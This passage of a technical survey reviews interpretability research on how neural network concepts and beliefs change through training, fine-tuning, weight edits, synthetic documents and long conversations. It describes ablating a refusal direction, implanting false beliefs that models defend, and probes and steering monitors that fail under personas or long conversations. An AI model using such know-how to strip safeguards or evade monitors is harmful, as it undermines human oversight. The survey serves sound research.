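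Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, with two sets of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias is an exact mediator between the two sets, and the redundant variable is the median toss, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second set leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first set's median, almost all of it from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

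However, the median does not determine the bias. It also does not mediate between the two sets of tosses, because 900 heads in the first set suggest about 900 in the second, while the median shows only that most tosses were heads. A goal that depends on which side is favoured would carry over to any model with an exact mediator, but the guarantee is weaker for a goal that depends on the precise bias, because neither set of tosses fixes the bias exactly.

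### How much noise a shared concept can bear

Exact natural latents almost never exist in a noisy world. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives the example of two observers who see the same random bit. Both can write it down, so they share exactly one bit. If the second observer instead sees an unrelated random bit 1% of the time, their observations still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but there is no longer any informative quantity that both can compute with certainty. One observer can now see a 0 while the other sees a 1, so if each applies a rule to their own bit and the two results always agree, the result must be the same whatever they see.

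*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how close two observers can get. The post calls the information about a concept that one view lacks and the other view supplies the *remainder*. For any concept and any two views, the two remainders satisfy

sum of the remainders = (information the concept carries about both views) − (information the views share) + (agreement the concept leaves unexplained)

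A fully mediating concept, one that completely explains why two views agree, usually contains more information than the views share, and so leaves a remainder. Jointly Gaussian views with a correlation of 0.8 share 0.74 bits, and the remainder is at least 0.42 bits per view. Leaving 0.05 bits of the agreement unexplained lowers this minimum to 0.26 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the minimum remainder for a fully mediating concept rises towards half a bit, but it drops to zero when the views are identical.

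The coin of unknown bias follows the same pattern. A second set of tosses as long as the first roughly halves the variance of an estimate of the bias, which provides half a bit of information about the bias however long the two sets are. How much that half bit matters depends on the goal. For a fair coin, the standard error of the estimated bias falls from about 0.016 after 1,000 tosses to 0.011 after 2,000. This difference hardly matters to someone who wants a roughly fair coin, but it can matter a great deal to a gambler who wins a fortune only if the bias exceeds one half.

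The Gaussian theory also predicts how a shared concept with several components, such as an object's shape, colour and position, changes as two observers' views diverge. According to *Introduction*, the post that opens the same series, the concept should lose its weakest components one at a time instead of blurring in all of them at once. This change would be local, but the theory's components are chosen to simplify the mathematics and need not match factors such as colour. The post also acknowledges that the real world isn't even approximately Gaussian.

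The remainder calculations use a looser redundancy condition than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The looser condition requires only that, once an observer has seen one part of the world, the other part adds almost nothing about the concept. A concept can meet this condition while containing some randomness of its own. For some time it was unclear whether the existence of a concept that meets the looser condition always implies the existence of one that meets the stricter condition. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof, but Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, reported a fatal flaw in one step.

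A computer-checked proof settled the question in August 2026 by showing that, for two observations, the stricter concept's total error is at most a fixed multiple of the looser one's. The first proof put this multiple at 1,771, and later work reduced it to 96. Even with a multiple of 96, a looser concept with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that there is a stricter concept with a total error of at most 0.96 bits. Numerical searches suggest that the true multiple is closer to 2, which would make the result far more useful.

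### Small disagreements and large changes

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) examines a case where their predictions are only close. In its example, a channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion (2⁻⁵⁰).

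Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees nothing for a shared concept to explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, and the KL divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits. That much evidence would therefore be enough to make Bob adopt a concept a million bits larger than his old one. The example generalises, so no bound based on this divergence alone can limit how much two agents' natural latents differ.

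The post proposes a partial repair, which builds each agent's latent by resampling every observation given the others. In the channel example, the agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observations, but they still disagree about which values are likely. A general version of this bound exists, but it loosens as the number of observations grows.

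Some readers questioned whether the example needs repair. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up brain activity, so a small update that transforms an ontology may be realistic. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep the two models of the channel separate and assign a probability to each, as people do with rival hypotheses. The evidence would then shift probability between ontologies the agent already had. Either way, the size of an update does not reliably indicate how many concepts it will change.

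### Goals outside the guarantee

Many human goals may depend on concepts that fail the redundancy condition. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one commenter notes that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. For example, two recordings of a friend's apology might be equally consistent with sincerity and with a good performance, so neither would show whether the friend was sincere. An agent could predict both recordings perfectly without having a concept of sincerity.

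*Natural Abstractions* leaves open whether human values as a whole are natural concepts. If they are, most advanced AI systems might learn them, and the remaining task would be to direct a system towards a concept it already has. If they are not, a system might still share many of the simpler concepts that values refer to, which would make its representations easier to interpret. Those shared concepts would carry over, like the ends of the corridor, but the designers would have to decide how to translate the rest, as with the middle.

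An AI system may also learn from data that humans cannot use, and so have concepts that people lack. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) argues that, to share a concept, a person and an AI need to agree only about the parts of the world over which that concept is defined. If a researcher found activations in a network that mediate between two sets of die rolls, those activations would have to encode the die's bias, whatever else the network had learned.

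Even a perfect translation of concepts does not determine an agent's goals. Two agents with the same five-cell model of the corridor can want to stand at opposite ends. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that human values take human concepts as their inputs, so an AI system that pursues those values needs its own version of the concepts and goals that depend on them. A system can track what people mean by "fair" and predict their judgements of fairness without pursuing fairness. Fine-tuning could change such a system's values without changing its ontology.

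## How concepts appear and reorganise during training

De Blanc's agent gained its fifth cell in a single step, whereas a neural network acquires its concepts over thousands of training steps. Researchers can save copies of the network during training, called *checkpoints*, and compare them. Because the set of concepts changes between checkpoints, these comparisons give the closest view yet of an ontology shift in a real network.

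### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint produces separate lists of features, and nothing links the entries in one list to those in another. The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, uses one list for all of them. It reads the activations that several checkpoints compute for the same text and produces a single set of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature has a different vector d for each checkpoint. The crosscoder rebuilds the activations of checkpoint c, apart from a constant, as

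f₁d₁ᶜ + f₂d₂ᶜ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its vectors. If a checkpoint does not use a feature, the feature's vector for that checkpoint only adds to the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The vector's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

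A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints by when they fire, even if their directions change. Suppose "red" points along (1, 0) at an early checkpoint and along (0, 1) at a late one. It fires on the same objects at both, so the crosscoder needs only one entry for it, with a vector for each checkpoint. This identifies "red" as an old feature that has moved. A new feature such as "purple" would have a vector of length zero at the early checkpoint and a longer one at the late checkpoint.

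The table shows what each of the five changes to the toy world should produce in an ideal crosscoder, and in a sparse autoencoder trained before the change and not retrained afterwards.

| Change | Crosscoder | Old sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Purple appears | a new entry, never active together with another colour | purple objects rebuilt badly |
| Colours begin to fade | extra colour entries, because colours now fire at different times | the same entries, active at different times |
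| The whole space rotates | the same entries with turned vectors | everything rebuilt badly |
| Texture appears | new entries, active alongside every colour | all objects rebuilt slightly worse |
| Tiles replace objects | most old entries end and new ones begin | everything rebuilt badly |

### Features that only seem new

Real crosscoders are less reliable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new. The paper compares a model before and after chat training, but the same problems can arise when comparing checkpoints.

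One is shrinkage, in which the penalty lowers a feature's fitted contribution, sometimes to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the later model's activations and 0.15 to the earlier model's. If the penalty is 0.4 times the contribution and the error is squared, the best solution lowers each contribution by 0.2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The feature's fitted contribution is then 0.8 in the later model and zero in the earlier one, so the earlier model appears to lack the feature.

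The other is duplication, where the crosscoder lists one concept twice, as if an old feature had vanished and a new one had replaced it. This can happen because a shared entry with a vector of length 1 in each model incurs the same penalty as two separate entries, one per model, each with a vector of length 1.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by checking whether a supposedly new feature also helped rebuild the earlier model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone failed this test. A BatchTopK version, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations instead of penalising vector length, largely avoided the problem because a duplicate feature takes up another of the limited places. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic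 found that features exclusive to one model tend to activate on much of the text and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

### Additions and mergers during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on two open Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints of each model, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Some features, mostly tied to single tokens, already existed in the random network and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often individual tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

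Features usually lasted once they formed. Most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000. The maximum is 66% because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step.

Some features formed gradually and others abruptly. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features).

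Shrinkage could make gradual growth look sudden, because a weak feature stays at zero until it is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty that also depends on vector length. As a check, they trained separate linear probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes' errors fell as the vectors grew (average correlation −0.87), so vector length seems to be a reasonable guide to a feature's presence.

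They also report that most feature directions turned sharply at around step 1,000, leaving the earlier and later vectors almost perpendicular. Most of the features in the average formed at about that time, and their earlier vectors were close to zero. The directions of those earlier vectors may be little more than noise, so the sharp turn may not be a rotation of the whole space, although it resembles one. After step 1,000, directions turned more slowly and stayed noticeably similar to their early versions.

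The main change was therefore the addition of features to a slowly turning space. A new feature could be a new value of an existing factor or part of a new factor. For example, the magazine feature that Ge and colleagues found might extend an existing factor for kinds of publication. Researchers could test this by checking whether it is ever active together with features for books or newspapers, as in the purple and texture rows of the table.

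Some apparent disappearances of concepts were artefacts. Three entries in one crosscoder responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different period of training that began and ended abruptly. Yet almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, and larger dictionaries split the concept into more entries. The concept seems to have persisted while the details of when it fired changed, which is closer to relearning a rule than to gaining or losing a concept.

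A feature can also persist but lose its role. To measure this, *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) estimated how much switching off each feature would weaken a model's preference for the correct verb form, then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints. For instance, effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at three checkpoints become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

They studied three open models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Accuracy then stayed level up to 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, important features included one for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans". By 4 billion there was one for plural nouns that describe people, and by 286 billion there were others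 for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over 3 trillion tokens.

BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, provides evidence that factors can merge during training. After 6 billion tokens, one of its features detected main verbs only in English, and the features that several languages shared mostly detected punctuation. After 341 billion tokens, languages in Latin script shared many more of their ten most important agreement features, although the overlap had dipped slightly at 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic remained more separate, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages concerned punctuation or brackets.

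Three checkpoints per comparison are too few to show whether these mergers were gradual or sudden. A feature that scores zero does not affect the agreement test, but the model may still use it elsewhere. The study also used the standard crosscoders that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some features that seem specific to one checkpoint may exist at others.

### A sudden jump with a gradual cause

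In pretraining, thousands of features form at different times. Grokking is easier to study because a network replaces one solution to a single task with another. In a typical run by Sheppard and colleagues, within 1,000 steps a small transformer learned to solve the 4,656 problems in division modulo 97 that it was trained on. For tens of thousands of steps after that, it solved almost none of the 4,656 problems held out of training. Its accuracy on them reached 99% at about step 79,000.

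A network can memorise the answer for each pair of numbers separately, but to generalise it has to use the structure the pairs share. For addition modulo 97, it could place the numbers from 0 to 96 around a circle, start at one number and move round by the other. Changing from a list of pairs to positions on a circle replaces all the factors in the representation, though the task is very small.

The internal evidence suggests that this change is gradual, even though accuracy jumps suddenly. According to Sheppard and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the regular structure behind grokking in modular addition forms gradually. Sheppard and colleagues' own plots for division show faint, partial versions of the final patterns well before the jump.

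Accuracy doesn't reflect this growth because only the highest-scoring answer counts. If the emerging rule adds 5 points to the correct answer but leftover memorisation adds 6 to a wrong one, the network still gets the problem wrong, as it would without the rule. Once the rule adds 7 points, the network gets it right. If this happens on most problems at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

Although some internal measures change smoothly, other studies that Sheppard and colleagues cite found that the activations' effective number of dimensions falls sharply shortly before or around the jump. This fall resembles the early collapse to a few dimensions in the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained, but it comes long after the network has fitted its data. The plots for division cover only selected parts of one network, so they don't show how much of the memorised solution survives elsewhere.

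### From base model to chat model

Developers turn a pretrained *base model* into a *chat model* by fine-tuning it to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. If fine-tuning mainly created new concepts, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a 2024 test on Mistral-7B in which the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, almost as much as the 99.01% preserved by an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. On the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base model's autoencoder did poorly. Linear probes trained on a base model often still work after it is fine-tuned into a chat model.

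In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, even in the base model. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the change of text. The small increase from switching models also rules out a large rotation of the whole space, which would have made the old dictionary fail.

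They argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call *feature drift*. In the toy world, this would mean that the model keeps its vocabulary and relearns the rules for using it. To test this, they selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% depending on depth. The dictionary describes each activation with 100 features, and on these tokens the two models typically shared about 18 to 67 of them.

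Such low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose tokens on which the models already disagreed. Small changes in the activations can also change which features make the top 100. For Gemma 3 1B, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measures drift during fine-tuning both in the raw activations and in their description by a fixed dictionary, so we can check whether the description changes more than the activations do. A useful control would be to add a small random change to the base model's activations and measure how much the top 100 features before and after overlap.

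The strongest evidence for feature drift concerns refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 dictionary features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this combination cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Adding the combination on harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them. A combination of the 64 features that responded most in the base model was far less effective, and only five features appeared in both sets. The base model therefore already had directions that could control refusal, but it activated different ones on harmful requests.

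Refusal may still contain something new, because the combination left about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The two models also received the requests in different formats, which may account for part of the difference in active features. Other kinds of fine-tuning may work differently. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study in which some training methods produced a distinct refusal mechanism.

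Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found many features specific to the chat model. Some responded to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% fired mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. To test the features' importance, the researchers added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 candidates closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the other half.

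The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the methods describe the same change differently. Suppose a "danger" feature used to fire on news about bombs, and after chat fine-tuning it also fires on requests to build one. A base dictionary records the same feature firing more often. A crosscoder gives both models the same firing pattern for each entry, so it needs a second entry, used only by the chat model, for the requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that fires at different times. A fixed base dictionary has the opposite weakness, since it has no entry for a new concept and leaves it unexplained.

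Crosscoders don't always favour new features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used them to study fine-tuning for reasoning, and found that the fine-tuning mostly reused features the base model already had and suppressed some that only the base model used. Crosscoders also miss a good deal of the difference between models. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about that difference over full replies as the crosscoder's features did.

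Researchers could separate the two explanations by correcting for any rotation, then searching a wide range of text for anything that activates the supposedly new feature's vector in the base model. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, offers another option, which is to start with a dictionary trained on the original model and fine-tune the dictionary as well as the model. Each entry can then change its direction and firing pattern while keeping its place in the list, although an entry that changes enough may come to represent a different concept.

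## How far a changed belief spreads: edited facts and long conversations

Pretraining and chat fine-tuning change thousands of things at once, so it is hard to say how far any one change should have spread. This is easier to judge for a single changed belief, although that is a smaller change than an ontology shift. If a model learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has joined a new club, it should also update the league he plays in, but not his nationality.

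Researchers have studied three ways to change a model's beliefs: editing its weights directly, training it on invented documents, and talking to it. "Belief" is shorthand here for what is true according to a model's answers, actions or internal representations, which can differ from one another.

### Editing one fact in the weights

An editing method treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Messi, club and Inter Miami. Widely used methods such as ROME and MEMIT change the weights of a few MLP layers in the middle of the model, where earlier work had located many factual associations. In the standard picture, the activations for the subject act as a key k, and a weight matrix W turns the key into a value Wk, which later layers use to produce the object. To change the fact, the method has to change this value by some vector r. The simplest way is to add to W the matrix

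Δ = r kᵀ / (k · k)

which gives Δk = r, as required. But the same matrix also acts on every other key. For a fact with key k′, the value changes by r multiplied by (k · k′)/(k · k). If the two keys have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the second fact receives 60% of the change meant for the first. Real methods add safeguards, but the basic difficulty remains. An edit spreads to facts with similar keys, whether or not they follow from the new fact.

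Factored keys would stop an edit from changing unrelated facts, but they wouldn't update facts that depend on the edited one. If a model stores a ball's colour, shape and price under perpendicular keys, editing the colour leaves both the shape and the price unchanged. If the price depends on the colour, it is now out of date.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) measures both kinds of failure with a benchmark called RippleEdits, which tests facts within two steps of each edit. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Prince should also become that person's sibling, and the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should have the same new sibling. Prince's mother should stay the same. Even though the researchers counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand, the editing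 methods averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across models.

When Cohen and colleagues examined failures in a LLaMA model edited with ROME, only 20.5% repeated the old answer. In another 45% the model abstained, for example by answering "unknown", and the rest were other wrong or unrelated answers. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on those subjects. LLaMA scored 29 points higher than with ROME when its weights were left unchanged and the prompt began with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact.

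Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured the two failures separately for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed took the right new value, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same lost their correct answer. AlphaEdit, a more recent method, restricts its updates to keep the values of a chosen set of stored keys exactly the same. It still disturbed 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed the same, probably because that set doesn't cover everything close to an edit.

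The two failures are also linked. Huang and colleagues found more damage when the keys of the facts to be preserved lay close to the edit or to one another. Among the facts that should change, edits spread better when the keys were moderately similar, but very similar keys could make the spread worse if the facts needed different new answers. This fits the calculation above, since two facts with almost the same key cannot easily receive very different changes.

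Similarity between the activations for two facts can predict how much editing one will affect the other, even when their topics are unrelated. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the activations for pairs of facts, then edited one fact in each pair and recorded how much the model's output changed for the other. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and output change was between 0.70 and 0.92. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise such correlations. Some of the similarity may also come from wording, because their 11,427 facts use only 212 prompt formats.

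### When an edit breaks a shared structure

Some edits do damage far beyond the facts around them. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on a toy world of 2,048 entities. Three orderings each arranged all the entities in a ring, and the training data described which entities were one to four steps apart. The trained network's activations formed matching rings, and it could infer relations that were not directly included in the data.

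The researchers then used ROME to insert false facts. If entity 6 comes after entity 5, an edit might put entity 7 there instead, at a distance of one from the truth, or entity 10, at a distance of four. To measure the effect inside the network, they recorded the distances between all pairs of entities in the activations before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁), and calculated

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

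where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. Suppose three entities are 2, 2 and 1 apart, and an edit moves one pair from 2 to 3 apart. The change has size 1 and the original distances have size √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so R is 1/3. A rotation of the whole space scores zero.

The table shows the average effect on a ring other than the edited one, whose relations ROME was supposed to preserve.

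| Distance between old and new fact | R | Loss of recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 20.84 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 25.32 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 27.28 | 75.4 |

The third ring, which ROME neither edited nor protected, was damaged about as much. Yet Nishi and colleagues report that the network had represented the three orderings as independent. So even when factors are represented separately, an edit to weights they share can change the representation of more than one.

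The false facts also contradicted the rest of their ring. If entity 10 directly follows entity 5 but all the other stated distances stay the same, no ring can satisfy them all. This inconsistency might explain some of the damage, but it cannot explain all of it. When the researchers corrected facts that the network had learned wrongly, which should have made its knowledge more consistent, recall still fell by about 22 points on average. The drop in accuracy closely tracked R across these corrections (r² = 0.905).

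R counts a change in size as distortion, so if every distance doubles, R is 1 even though the ring keeps its shape. The paper's plots do show rings breaking up, though, and the damage grows with R. Nishi and colleagues varied the edit rather than the ring's shape directly, so they don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the errors.

They found a milder version of the same effect in Llama 3 8B, which arranges the months of the year in a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that August comes eight months after January. As the error in these statements grew from one month to three, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell.

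### Beliefs implanted with documents

Training on documents can spread a false fact much further through a model's reasoning. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false fact as true, and researchers fine-tune the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit on 24 false facts. They used 40,000 documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and their main target model was Llama 3.3 70B.

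The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were false but conceivable events from before that date, or subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The most absurd contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

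The researchers tested how far a belief spread by asking questions that depended on it without mentioning it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Document training and prompting both carried the false facts into such answers, though less reliably for the egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

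When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single account, the model still answered direct questions in line with the false fact, but applied it much less to indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge. Varied documents may also state more of the fact's consequences outright, in which case the model could be recalling some of them instead of working them out. Removing every document that mentions a tested consequence would separate these explanations.

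Prompting and document training differed most when the false fact was challenged. Prompted models often abandoned it when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it. Document-trained models usually defended it over four turns of debate, except for some egregious facts. A false belief could also affect some relevant tasks but not others. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

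Standard truth probes, trained to separate true statements from false ones, did not show this difference between the methods. Under both prompting and document training, they usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Since prompted models readily stopped asserting the claim, this probe result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

A stricter probe had to detect implanted falsehoods while still recognising ordinary facts and implanted truths. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, it caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the false facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five conceivable false events set before then. Where the probe succeeded, it may have been responding to the style of the documents, which used words such as "surprising" more often than web pages do.

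Document training can also make a belief spread too far. Without safeguards, models brought up the implanted fact where it was irrelevant. After training on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio was approved, a model might mention the drug when advising on a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. In a small Qwen model, even the activations on unrelated web text shifted towards the implanted topic. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data helped, as did starting each document with a tag that the model was not trained to predict. Together these measures removed most of the excess spread and weakened the belief only a little. How prominent a fact is in a model is therefore partly separable from whether the model believes it.

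### Reversals within a conversation

A conversation can change what a model says and does without changing its weights. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after various tasks. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts. The researchers also gave models tasks in which each available action implied a position, and GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing.

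In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the answer to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Their *margin score* is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual answer, summed over all the questions. If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual answer scores −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, because the probe now scores the non-factual answer higher.

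A control showed how such a probe can mislead. The user announced that it was "opposite day", and the model gave wrong answers to two example questions. The margin for other science questions then turned negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. For the main experiments, Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that it had to find a direction that tracked the facts in both.

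This more robust probe still reversed over two longer conversations, but only for the topics under discussion, and the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same in both. Gemma's accuracy when it answered for itself showed a similar pattern. One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but repeating the first with Gemma's own replies gave similar results.

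| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The correct answers about the model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra results are the clearer case. They also show some spread beyond the topic. Accuracy on questions about identity, such as whether Gemma is a large language model, fell by almost 27 points in a conversation where the model had claimed to be a god.

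The conversation can also reverse the effect of an intervention. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction in the activations just before the answer. Pushing the activations along it made Gemma more likely to say yes, but after the chakra conversation the same push made it more likely to say no. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation is not guaranteed to work in another. This is a problem for any monitor or control that relies on a fixed direction. In smaller models, the reversals were weaker at 12 billion parameters and the effect changed little at 4 billion.

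Another experiment suggests that strengthening a belief in conversation also strengthens related beliefs. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, had Llama 3.1 8B play 3,309 characters based on survey data while a second copy tried to make one of each character's beliefs more extreme. Over 30 turns, a related belief strengthened in step with the targeted one, while an unimportant belief stayed fairly stable. However, some related beliefs were close to paraphrases of the target. In one pair, the first belief linked satisfying jobs to well-being and the second linked meaningful work to mental health. The unimportant beliefs were trivial, such as mountains being more inspiring than beaches, so there may have been little to strengthen. A better test would use beliefs that matter just as much to the character but are unrelated to the target.

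### A changed belief or a role

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals they found reflect a role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin for questions about consciousness swung back and forth with the speaker, more than a settled belief should. Stories about a civilisation inside the sun or a conscious language model had much less effect, presumably because they were clearly fiction. After the user in the chakra conversation revealed that it was an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved a good part of the way back.

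Stable general facts do not settle the question, because role-playing can also change some beliefs and leave others intact. Someone playing a believer in chakras still knows that sound cannot travel through a vacuum. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found this selectivity after fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical figures. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin should accept that light travels through an invisible ether, but not every other false claim about light. When challenged, the models defended their characters' false beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for similar falsehoods that the characters would have rejected.

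The 14.2% rate of defence also shows how weakly the models held the beliefs, since they often withdrew a claim while staying in character. After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored only 0.05 higher on a truth probe, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A more intensive method, which trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and then on the character's own reflections, raised the rate of defence to 62.3% but the probe score by only 0.124. A model can therefore defend false beliefs much more often with only a modest change in how it represents their truth.

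Slocum and colleagues found that prompts made truth probes classify false facts as true, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts to play a character barely changed probe results, although both studies used Llama 3.3 70B. One likely reason for the difference is that the first study's prompts were written to convince the model that a fact was true, while the second's told it whom to play. This doesn't explain the large effect of the conversations in Lampinen and colleagues' study. The conversations' length may matter, or the probes may have measured something other than truth.

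Probes are particularly unreliable when a model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that they often fail when a model adopts a persona that contradicts the facts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how this can happen without any loss of information. If a model always gives the answer its instructions call for, a probe trained on those examples cannot tell the true answer from the prescribed one. A probe trained on a mixture of contexts in which the two differed recovered the true answer perfectly in the paper's main test.

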